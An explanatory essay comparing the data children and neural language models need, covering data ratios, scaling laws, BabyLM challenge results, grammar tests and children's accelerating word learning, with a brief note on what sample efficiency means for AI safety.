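# How much data children and neural networks need to learn, and what the difference means for AI safety

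## What sample efficiency means and how much data each learner gets

Children learn their first language from tens of millions of words, while large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from tens of trillions. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts step by step using data.) *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a rough upper bound of 30 to 40 million words heard by age three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in its first stage of training, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is about 800,000 times as much language as a child who has heard 40 million words.

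The 800,000 figure is a ratio of data received. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance on a given test. The ratio would measure the difference in sample efficiency only if the toddler and the model did equally well on some test, and they plainly do not, since the model can write software.

It also matters when the counting starts. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), observes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Those 20 hours come after some 16 years of looking, moving and judging distances, which at 16 waking hours a day is roughly 93,000 hours. Counting them multiplies the teenager's data more than four thousand times. (Patel does count them, and still puts the data behind Waymo's and Tesla's driving systems three to four orders of magnitude higher, that is, a thousand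 to ten thousand times.)

### A learning curve

The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for a language model is the average surprisal of the tokens in the text. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero, and a token given a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

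Frank's experiments supply a convenient curve. Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, trained small networks of the GPT-2 design, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, on between half a million and 24 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. The test was the average surprisal of several hundred words from a standard checklist of toddlers' vocabulary. It fell along this line, where D is the number of words of training data:

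$$L = 2.94 + \frac{312}{D^{0.32}}$$

On that curve, a model needs about 6.5 million words to bring surprisal down to 5.0 and 15.5 million to reach 4.5. Reaching 3.5 would take about 380 million words if the curve holds beyond the range of the experiment. The curve never falls below 2.94, however much data the model gets.

A better learner, with the same floor but an exponent of 0.40 instead of 0.32, would need about 1/23 of the first learner's data to reach a score of 5.0, 1/52 to reach 3.5, and 1/210 to reach 3.0. Because the ratio between the same two learners varies this much with the target score, a ratio quoted without its target tells a reader very little.

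The curve also shows how earlier training can make a learner look more efficient. Suppose one copy of Frank's model has already learned from 12 million words. If it continues along the same curve, it needs another 3.5 million to reach 4.5, while an untrained copy needs all 15.5 million. If we ignored the first 12 million words, the trained copy would seem more than four times as efficient, though both copies learn in the same way.

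A learner's prior is what it assumes or already knows before it sees the data in question. A newborn's prior comes from evolution. An untrained network's prior comes from its design, which makes some patterns easier to learn than others. A pretrained network has a very large prior, and *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use it. With fine-tuning, a second, more specialised round of training changes the model's weights. With in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples into the model's input, and the weights don't change. A model that learns a new task from five examples in its input looks extremely efficient if we count only those examples, but extremely inefficient if we also count the pretraining data.

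### The scaling law

Frank's curve is a reduced form of a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of its data. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose model Chinchilla gave the law its usual name:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, because even a perfect predictor could not determine which of several sensible words a speaker will choose. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited data. Researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to the results. Frank kept the size fixed at 124 million parameters, so any loss due to size is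 constant and is included in the simpler curve's 2.94.

The exponent β determines how much more data a given improvement takes. At 0.32, doubling the data removes about a fifth of the loss that more data can still remove, and halving that loss takes nearly nine times as much data. These proportions stay the same throughout training, whereas Frank's evidence indicates that children's word learning speeds up. Because the size and data terms are added together, increasing N does not reduce the data term, which limits how far a larger model can make up for missing data.

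### Corpus and exposure

"Amount of data" can mean the corpus, which is the distinct text available, or exposure, which counts every presentation of that text, including repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article that a model reads ten times, which adds a thousand words to the corpus but ten thousand to exposure.

The distinction matters in BabyLM, a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train language models on about as much text as a child might encounter. Its main track allows a corpus of 100 million words and its smaller track 10 million. At first entrants could repeat that text as often as they liked, and in the 2024 round entries that used more computation tended to score higher. *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025) therefore limited the total number of words a model could be trained on, counting repeats. The current rules, set out in *BabyLM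 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keep the limits at one billion words for the main track and 100 million for the smaller one, which usually means ten passes through the corpus. The organisers accept that children may keep learning from the memory of something they heard, but consider hundreds of repetitions of every sentence implausible for a child.

Some of Frank's networks trained on a corpus of 24 million words, chosen to approximate a three-year-old's input. They made up to 20 passes through it, so they processed up to 480 million words, counting repeats.

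### How many words children hear

Frank puts children's input at between 100,000 and one million words a month. A central estimate comes from hand transcriptions of the speech around 42 children. Adults spoke about 1,537 words an hour to them, which at 12 waking hours a day comes to about 561,000 words a month and 20 million by the third birthday. The hourly rate varies considerably between children, and a rate one standard deviation lower or higher gives a total of about 12 million or 35 million. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) gives a range of 10 to 33 million by age three for American children. That range comes from a 1995 study by Betty Hart and Todd Risley, which is also one of the two studies behind Frank's hourly rate, so the estimates are not fully independent.

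*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three published ranges for the number of words a child has heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million.

BabyLM's figure of 100 million words is an estimate of how many a child has heard by the onset of adolescence, at about 12 or 13. *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024) traces it to an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year. Over 12 years, that comes to 24 to 84 million words, and the organisers rounded the upper figure up to 100 million, so it is best read as a ceiling.

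Patel estimates that a person takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. This assumes the person hears and sees 2,000 words an hour, 16 waking hours a day, for 18 years, which comes to about 210 million. With Frank's 12 waking hours a day, the same rate gives 158 million. Carrying Frank's monthly figure for toddlers forward unchanged to age 18 gives 121 million.

Part of the spread comes from what people count. The annual estimate behind BabyLM includes all speech around the child, including overheard speech, as *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) points out, while Frank's hourly rate covers only what adults say to the child. Converting between the two requires knowing what share of the speech is addressed to children, and the evidence on that is poor. Emmanuel Dupoux, in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), used 62 to 64 percent and warned readers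 to treat the resulting estimates with caution. But *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* found that children in every group it compared heard more speech between adults than speech meant for them. A count of child-directed speech therefore misses about a third of what the child hears if Dupoux's share is right, and more than half if the later finding is.

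*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that reading would add about 10 million words a year for a young person who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week. That raises the upper bound for a twenty-year-old from 200 million words to 400 million.

Families also differ in how much they talk around their children. Hart and Risley reported a gap of 30 million words by age four between children of professional parents and children of parents on welfare. *The education word gap emerges by 18months* notes that they recorded 42 Kansas families for an hour a month, only six of them on welfare, and extrapolated linearly. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* found almost no difference by mother's education at six and twelve months. It did find enormous variation within each group, with some families speaking fewer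 than 4,000 words a day around the infant and others more than 35,000. Over three years, those rates would add up to about 4 million and 38 million words. Frank's 2023 article puts the lower bound for children in settings with little talk at 6 million words by age five and 30 million by age twenty. These children still learn to talk and can pick up the rules of a new board game at school.

### How many tokens models get

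Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, so the firm figures come from developers who publish technical reports. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining stages that add up to about 8.2 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, and *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the largest total of the four, at 33 trillion. The table divides each total by the upper figure for a three-year-old, BabyLM's figure for a 13-year-old and Patel's figure for an 18-year-old.

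| Model | Pretraining tokens | Ratio at age 3 (40 million words) | Ratio at age 13 (100 million) | Ratio at age 18 (200 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 205,000 | 82,000 | 41,000 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 313,000 | 125,000 | 63,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 388,000 | 155,000 | 78,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 825,000 | 330,000 | 165,000 |

These numbers are accurate to within a factor of two or three at best. The table divides tokens by words, and Frank's 24 million words of conversation came to about 47 million tokens, so at that rate every ratio should be halved. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Motif 3's tokenizer can join several words into one token, and its developers calculate that the same training text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other tokenizers they compared. In the age-three column,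 40 million words is an upper bound, and Frank's central estimate is half that. Using the central estimate would double the ratios in that column and cancel out the halving.

Other differences are harder to quantify. Much of the text used to train models is nothing like a child's input. Wilcox and colleagues note, for example, that about 17 percent of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 was computer code. The counts also leave out models' training after pretraining and children's non-language input, which researchers have tried to measure in bits.

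### Why published ratios run from a thousandfold to a millionfold

The standard statement of the "data gap" comes from Frank's 2023 article. It compared children with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model trained on 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla, trained on about a trillion, and put the difference at three to five orders of magnitude. The low end compares GPT-3 with the twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week, a ratio of 500 billion to 400 million, or 1,250. The high end compares Chinchilla with a five-year-old who hears little speech, a ratio of about 170,000.

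Models have grown since, and comparing the same five-year-old with DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives a ratio of 5.5 million. A writer using defensible figures can therefore get any ratio from a thousand to several million, depending on which model and person they choose.

Patel's "close to a million fold" compares a mid-range estimate of the words a person receives with a high estimate of the tokens a model receives. Patel says frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If a person receives 200 million words, 10 trillion tokens gives a ratio of 50,000, and a ratio of a million requires 200 trillion tokens. Some unpublished model may have trained on that many, but the largest documented count in the table gives a ratio of 165,000.

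The arithmetic above leaves out how well each learner performs on a test, and the choice of test can change the answer more than any of the choices already discussed. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best early BabyLM entries, trained on 100 million words or less, came within a few percentage points of people at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Most of the gap disappears on that test when data is measured by corpus size. But models of that kind barely learn in context, so the gap remains wide for learning a new task from a few examples. Frank remarked in 2023 that language models trained on human-like amounts of text produced incoherent continuations at best, and in 2026 Choshen and colleagues still described in-context learning as hard to produce at this scale.

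Frank offered three possible explanations for children's advantage: what they know or assume from the start, the sights and sounds that accompany words, and how much of their language comes from people talking with them. Frank also warned that some of the apparent gap may come from uneven testing, because psychologists give children simple tasks with a lot of support while engineers give models hard tasks with none. Frank still expected a gap under matched tests, since adults pass most of the tests that engineers give models and have encountered far less language than the models.

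People who work on AI safety have practical reasons to follow these measurements. Patel argues that recent progress has come mostly from more and better data, with hundreds of human experts producing examples for each skill. He also argues that AI companies plan to automate AI research first and leave the sample efficiency problem to the automated researchers. If they succeed, forecasts that assume every new skill needs a large, purpose-made dataset will underestimate the pace of progress. People would also have less time to notice and correct faults if a system could learn a skill from a handful of examples after release. A developer who has to assemble data for a skill knows roughly what is coming and can prepare tests for it. No one can train or test a system for every circumstance it will meet, so its safety depends partly on how it behaves in situations unlike its training data. It is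 an open question whether a learner that needs fewer examples would behave better in those situations.

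## Learning grammar from a child's amount of text

Children handle syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, according to research cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Grammar is therefore a good subject for comparing children and neural networks on roughly equal terms, because researchers can train a network on tens of millions of words and check whether it has learned the rules a five-year-old follows.

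The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in linguistics predicts that a neural network won't learn grammar from a child's amount of text. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that the speech a child hears is compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children settle on essentially the same one. He concluded that children start out with constraints specific to language, called Universal Grammar, which exclude nearly all the others.

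The usual illustration is the English yes/no question. To turn "The boy is tall" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front. A child who had heard only short sentences like this might infer the rule "move the first 'is'", which is linear, meaning that it depends only on word order. The correct rule, "move the 'is' of the main clause", is hierarchical, meaning that it depends on how phrases sit inside one another. The two rules give different results only for longer sentences, such as "The boy who is smiling is tall". The linear rule produces "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Is the boy who is smiling tall?" The argument is that children rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is correct, yet choose the hierarchical rule anyway.

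A standard neural network has no built-in grammar. If one learned the hierarchical rule from a child's input, we would know that the rule can be learned without language-specific constraints, though we still wouldn't know how children learn it. We would learn less from a failure, since the cause might be the network's design, its size, the training procedure, or having nothing to see and no one to talk to.

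### The BabyLM tests

Much of this work takes place in the BabyLM challenge, which has tracks of 10 million and 100 million words and limits models to about ten passes through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 100-million-word corpus the organisers supply. It contains 29 million words from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and most of the rest is recorded conversation. Entrants can use their own text instead if they stay within the word limit.

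The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing" (a made-up example). The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) tests whether a model gives a sentence a higher probability in a context that fits it. For example, "The table is above the cup" should be more probable after "Mia put the cup under the table" than after "Mia put the cup on the table". Random guessing again scores 50 percent.

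In entity tracking, the model reads a description of objects being moved between numbered boxes and has to work out what each box holds at the end. For example, box 1 contains a bell, box 2 contains a map, and someone moves the bell to box 2. The model should give the highest probability to the statement that box 2 contains the map and the bell. The 2025 version has five candidate answers, so guessing scores 20 percent. The wrong answers include what the box held earlier and what a neighbouring box holds now.

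Models take these tests without any further training. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and entrants first fine-tune the model on each task. BabyLM also scores how closely models resemble people, including how well a model's surprisal predicts the time people spend reading each word and whether the model learns words in the order children do.

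The BabyLM organisers looked into replacing the fine-tuned tasks with prompts but found that models of this size don't learn in context reliably enough. Charpentier and colleagues point to earlier research on induction heads, the parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern in the input and repeat what followed it. In that research, induction heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, while a BabyLM entry may process at most a billion words.

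### How GPT-BERT combines two kinds of prediction

GPT-BERT won the 2024 round, and the organisers have used it as a baseline since. It is named after two families of model. GPT models predict each token from the tokens before it, while BERT models fill in hidden tokens using the tokens on both sides.

BERT normally predicts a hidden fifth token at position five, while GPT predicts the fifth token at position four. GPT-BERT shifts the predictions for hidden tokens back by one, so both kinds of prediction come out at position four. The same weights can then train on both tasks and work in either mode afterwards. In the 2025 baselines, the share of hidden tokens fell from 30 to 15 percent during training.

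A masked model learns only from the tokens that are hidden, whereas a next-token model learns from every token. Masking may still suit a small corpus, because if each pass through the text hides different tokens, the model has something new to predict each time. This is probably part of the reason masked models do well in BabyLM.

The organisers trained three versions on 100 million words, with masked prediction making up about 6, 50 and 94 percent of the training. When the models could use the words on both sides of the one they were predicting, they averaged 62.0, 62.7 and 63.0 on the language tasks, so the mix hardly mattered. When they had to work from left to right, they scored 60.2, 60.1 and 57.8. Some of the advantage of masked models therefore comes from using later words during the test, which a child listening to speech can't do. Bazin and colleagues also question masked models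 as models of children, because people produce sentences too, which a purely masked model is not built to do.

### The 2025 results

No competition entry beat GPT-BERT on the language tasks in the 100-million-word track. The table gives averages from Charpentier and colleagues. Its GPT-BERT scores are for the version trained with equal shares of the two kinds of training, when it could read the text on both sides of a word.

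| Model | Corpus | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (baseline) | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Simple Diffusion | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-BERT (baseline) | 10 million | 57.3 | 13.4 |
| MoEP | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 (baseline) | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 |

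Entrants did better in the smaller track. AMLM-Hard-Decay, which hides the tokens it finds hardest to predict more often, beat GPT-BERT by one point on the language tasks. MoEP, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, came well ahead on human-likeness. (The abstract on the paper's citation page credits the 100-million-word track with beating earlier winners, but the scores in the paper show this only for the 10-million-word track.)

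GPT-BERT scored only 5.4 points higher when trained on ten times as much text, even though the larger version also had about four times as many parameters. The best entry trained on 10 million words scored practically the same as the best competition entry trained on 100 million.

On BLiMP, some models trained on 100 million words or less came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All of them fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, and they scored within a few points of chance on EWoK. This may be because nearly every sentence gives a model practice with agreement or word order, while a fact about cups and tables may come up once or never. A good BLiMP score is therefore weak evidence that a model understands what it reads.

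Small differences in score are also more reliable on some tests than on others. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK and entity tracking as supplementary because their scores appear noisier than BLiMP's. The intermediate models that entrants submit show how scores change during training. BLiMP scores rose fairly steadily. Scores on a test of the past tense of made-up verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve. Entity tracking scores in the larger track started high, fell, and recovered, so a single score from the middle of training on that test could easily mislead.

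### The 2026 round

The organisers do not appear to have published their 2026 findings yet, so the figures come from entrants' papers and snapshots of the public leaderboard. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 averages because the list of tasks has changed. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the organisers added GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical commonsense, shortly before the deadline.

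*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* lists ten entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September, two from the team behind the report and the eight highest-scoring ones from others. Their BLiMP scores ranged from 67.1 to 73.1. Their GlobalPIQA scores ranged from 36.1 to 40.7. Guessing would score 37.5 on the English version, which gives equal weight to its group of four-choice questions and its group of two-choice questions. Entity tracking scores ranged from 16.6 to 29.4, which is also close to guessing if the test still has five candidate answers.

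Qiushi Engine, an AI research system from a team at Zhejiang University, took first place. The team reports that the system searched the literature, developed methods, ran experiments and analysed the results autonomously. It first built a model, partly by restating passages in fewer words and using the words it saved for other material. It then ran controlled experiments on what models learn from different kinds of repetition. One finding was that a model can recover its performance on familiar examples and still be unable to carry out the same computation with new ones.

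Qiushi Engine then used these findings to continue training the first model. Suppose someone in a text moves a key from a drawer to a box, and the model later has to predict where the key is. If the nearby words reveal the answer, the model can predict it without using the earlier sentence. The system therefore hid more of the nearby clues, trained the model on selected words, and added a step to keep the model's predictions on ordinary text from drifting. It ran this procedure twice from the same starting model, and both runs beat ordinary continued training.

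The overall score rose from 42.02 to 42.25, and the best rival scored 41.80. The lead is narrow, but all ten entries were within 1.6 points of each other. Patel expects AI companies to leave the sample efficiency problem to automated researchers. Qiushi Engine is a small working example of this, though so far it has improved the score by only 0.23 points. On physical commonsense, no entry in the snapshot scored more than about three points above guessing.

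Less is known about the 100-million-word track. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard was 80.75 percent on 6 May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 59.54 on EWoK, the highest of 55 entries at the time of writing. That EWoK score is better than in 2025 but less than ten points above guessing.

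In a new multilingual track, entrants have 100 million words to divide among English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first at the time of submission by summarising the English corpus and translating it into the other two languages. It also used a larger model that reads individual characters, and the combination scored 11 points above the baseline.

A separate Chinese competition limited training text to 102 million words but did not limit the number of passes through it. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) scored models from 18 teams on language understanding, knowledge of Chinese characters, and how well the models' internal states predicted brain activity. The winning model made 60 passes through about 93 million words, a total exposure of 5.6 billion words, which is more than five times what BabyLM allows.

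The winner, whose training text included 6.8 million words of facts about pronunciation, character structure and grammar, scored 91.6 on the character test. Among the top eleven teams, character scores ranged from 50 to 92 while language understanding scores stayed between 56 and 61, so the ranking mostly reflects which teams prepared for the character test. The winner applied what it had learned to pairs of same-sounding characters that the added facts had not paired, but its knowledge of character structure depended much more on which characters the facts covered. BERT-base-Chinese, trained on a much larger corpus, scored 66 on language understanding, five points above the best entry.

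### What helped and what did not

BabyLM entries usually differ in several ways at once, so the rankings are weak evidence about any single technique. Still, across years, changes to the training objective and to the architecture have tended to produce the strongest entries. Charpentier and colleagues also found that smaller choices, such as the length of the excerpts or the number of examples in each weight update, could matter as much as a new architecture. After the competition capped exposure, more computation was associated with higher scores only among entries that learned from a teacher model.

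Rewriting the training text sometimes helped. Adding simplified passages to the originals improved results, but replacing the originals with them could make results worse. Recombining fragments of existing sentences worked best when the new sentences made up about half of the corpus, and performance fell when synthetic text made up most of it. When entrants added only the kind of questions adults ask children, models overfit to that style.

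Arranging the text from easy to hard has been the most popular idea in the competition, partly because it resembles a child's experience. Entrants have ordered sentences by length, vocabulary and grammatical complexity without consistent gains. In the multilingual setting, *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) found that mixing three languages throughout training worked better than presenting them in a planned order. Selecting text based on the model's current state has been more successful, for example by choosing passages it predicts poorly. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the benefit to grouping examples that have similar effects on the model, regardless of the direction of the order.

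Images have not helped so far. No image-and-text entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024. The only such entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on the language tasks, while the better baseline scored 55.8. The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, was part of the problem. It is too early to conclude from these results that seeing the world doesn't help a learner.

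Training through conversation with a teacher model has done little better. In the winning 2025 entry, the student model completed stories and a Llama model scored the results for coherence, readability and creativity. The student scored 54.4 on the language tasks, against 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 trained only on the corpus. For 2026, Choshen and colleagues merged both kinds of training into the ordinary tracks, citing a shortage of entries as well as weak results.

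Beinborn (2026) found in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* that training a model on music or artificial grammars before language can also lower its loss. But this did not consistently improve results on language tests, and extra language data was more efficient.

### How much the training resembles childhood

Bazin and colleagues reviewed this research from the standpoint of the philosophy of science, and doubt that it supports conclusions about children. One of their objections is that researchers have no agreed definition of a developmentally plausible corpus, and that the winners have moved away from children's input. GPT-BERT's 2024 entry drew equally on the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and synthetic text, and only about 10 percent of its training text was child-directed speech. The 2025 winner on the language tasks in the 10-million-word track used no child-directed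 speech. Even CHILDES, the usual source of such speech, contains a good deal of speech by the children themselves.

The content of the corpus has little effect on the scores. In one comparison, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that a child's input should make a difference if these networks learned as children do, and they infer that networks and children learn differently.

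This inference is uncertain because BLiMP covers constructions common to almost any English text, so it may be a poor test for detecting the benefits of child-directed speech. On a test of rarer constructions, GPT-2 did better after training on a child-oriented corpus than after training on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues also acknowledge that developmental researchers disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them.

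Researchers also disagree about letting models train on the same text repeatedly. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion, about five times Patel's estimate of what a person takes in by adulthood. A child hears most sentences once. The organisers set no limit on passes in the first two rounds, reasoning that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this assumption, which implies a lot about how children learn syntax.

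The organisers had already moved partly towards this view by capping exposure, though Choshen and colleagues still accept that memory could add to learning. The organisers have not limited computation, in part because some estimates suggest that BabyLM entries use no more of it than a child's brain does. The disagreement is about how often a child in effect hears a sentence again by remembering it, and the limit of ten exposures is a judgement rather than a measurement.

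Bazin and colleagues also report doubts about minimal pairs. Critics point out that people can tell a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version beside it, which is harder than choosing between two sentences. Other researchers defend the method, arguing that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mainly on its meaning, and that comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning cancels out that effect.

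The human score is also less reliable than it seems. It comes from 20 paid participants who judged 335 pairs each, while a model judges all 67,000. Individual participants scored close to 90 percent, and their pooled answers scored 96 percent. The best BabyLM result, GPT-BERT's 86 percent in 2024, is therefore a few points or ten points below the human score, depending on which figure we use. That result also predates the cap on exposure.

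### Linear and hierarchical rules

BLiMP leaves out many of the constructions that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about, and models trained on a child's amount of text do much worse on the omitted ones. Yedetore and colleagues tested the question rule in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023). They trained an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time, and a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on nearly ten million words of CHILDES. Both networks behaved more as if they had learned the linear rule than the hierarchical one.

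The first BabyLM round also used a different kind of test, called MSGS, which gives a model examples that fit two rules at once and then checks which rule the model follows. One rule might concern the sentence's surface, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other its structure, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most entries followed the surface rule. The winner of the 100-million-word track showed a weak preference for the structural rule.

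Later studies have extended the result to other constructions. Lan and colleagues (2024) tested the networks from the question experiment on sentences such as "Which report did you file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading". According to Bazin and colleagues, the networks scored barely above chance. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) covers a wider set of constructions. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent overall and hardly better than chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words, about what a five-year-old has heard, did not fix its performance on questions.

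Ahuja and colleagues (2025) had a more favourable result, finding that transformers trained to predict the next word settled on hierarchical rules. But the training text consisted of artificial sentences, and Bazin and colleagues set the study aside because it used no speech to children.

Some psychologists and linguists have argued that large language models refute Chomsky's argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results don't support this, because consistently good syntax still takes far more text than a child receives. They also say the networks' failures don't show that children need Universal Grammar. Children may start with a preference for hierarchical rules, or they may get help from the situations in which they hear sentences, whereas the networks in these experiments learned only from transcripts.

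## Learning words: children speed up and language models do not

Researchers can track vocabulary as it grows, whereas a grammar test measures what a model knows after a fixed amount of text. Parents can report each month which words a child says, and researchers can test a network on the same words as its training data grows. Frank compared children and language models in 2026 and concluded that children learn more from each word they hear as they get older, but language models don't. If so, children's advantage grows with age, and no single ratio describes the data gap.

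### Buckets and drops

A common account of word learning treats each word as a bucket. Every time a child hears the word, a drop falls into its bucket, and when the bucket is full the child has learned the word. Harder words like "if" have larger buckets than easier words like "ball", and the buckets of common words fill faster than those of rare ones.

This account explains why toddlers' vocabularies seem to explode. If children need to hear a few words only a small number of times to learn them, and many words a moderate number of times, they will learn few words in the first months and a great many soon afterwards, even though each hearing contributes the same amount. So, as the psychologist Bob McMurray pointed out in 2007, a child who learns more new words each month isn't necessarily getting better at learning.

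Frank's version, the accelerating accumulator, allows the drops to grow. It gives child i an ability θ and word j a difficulty δ, and sets the probability that the child says the word with the Rasch formula, which comes from the theory of testing:

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. Ability then changes with age:

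$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

Here t is the child's age in months and a₀ is a reference age of 18 months, at which the middle term is zero. ξ (xi) is the child's baseline efficiency, which combines how much speech the child hears with how much the child gains from it. H, the number of waking hours in a month, only sets the scale, and Frank uses 365. The important term is κ (kappa), which determines how steeply ability rises with age.

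The odds that a child says a word, P/(1 − P), grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, the odds are proportional to age. They are also proportional to the number of words the child has heard, provided adults talk to the child at a steady rate. Frank found no appreciable change in that rate between 8 and 36 months in four sets of recordings. If κ is above 1, each month adds more to the odds than the month before.

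A child's age increases by a third between 18 and 24 months. At κ = 1, the odds of saying a word rise by a factor of 4/3 over that period. At κ = 11, they rise by a factor of (4/3)¹¹, or about 24. If a child has a 10 percent chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 13 percent at κ = 1 and 72 percent at κ = 11.

### Children and GPT-2 on the same words

Frank's data on children come from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The analysis covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three completed checklists, from five datasets in three languages.

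| Learner | Children | κ from Frank's model | κ from the curve used for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| GPT-2 | | | 1.2 |

With κ fixed at 1, the model fitted badly. Its estimates of when children learn the toddler words on the checklist ranged from 5 months to 254 months, or about 21 years. Frank also used the earlier checklists of 371 Norwegian children to predict a later one. With five earlier checklists, a model with acceleration predicted better than one without it for 92 percent of the children. Giving each child a separate rate of acceleration did not improve the predictions further, so the exponents describe children in general much better than they describe any one child.

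For the networks, Frank measured how surprisal at each of 609 checklist words fell during training and fitted an S-shaped curve to each decline. The exponent, κ, reflects how quickly the network completes that decline as its data grow. Some measurements followed one network through repeated passes over the full CHILDES corpus, while others compared 180 networks trained on 18 amounts of it. Neither set showed acceleration, and the median κ was 1.16. Four older networks of different designs, trained on books and Wikipedia, gave similar values.

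The right-hand column of the table applies the networks' curve to the children's data. The children's exponents fall, partly because averaging over children who start talking at different ages makes the curve less steep. Correcting for this gives exponents between 10.4 and 13.8.

Frank also compared proportional returns, meaning the share of the remaining loss that a given proportional increase in data removes. The networks' return stayed at 0.32, the exponent of their scaling law, while the children's rose with age. This comparison adds less than it seems to, because an S-shaped curve can raise the return to as much as 1 even if the drops never grow. The children's returns exceed 1 because Frank calculated them from the fitted accumulator, which already contains the high κ.

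All these results concern learning that changes a network's weights. A large pretrained model can also learn a new word from its input without changing its weights, but models trained on only as much text as a child's language exposure can't do this reliably. A preschooler might hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

### Which words come first

Frank borrowed the S-shaped curves from *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2022), which compared the order in which children and networks learn words. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children say it. The paper defined the equivalent for a network as the training step at which surprisal at the word has fallen halfway from random guessing to the lowest value the network reaches.

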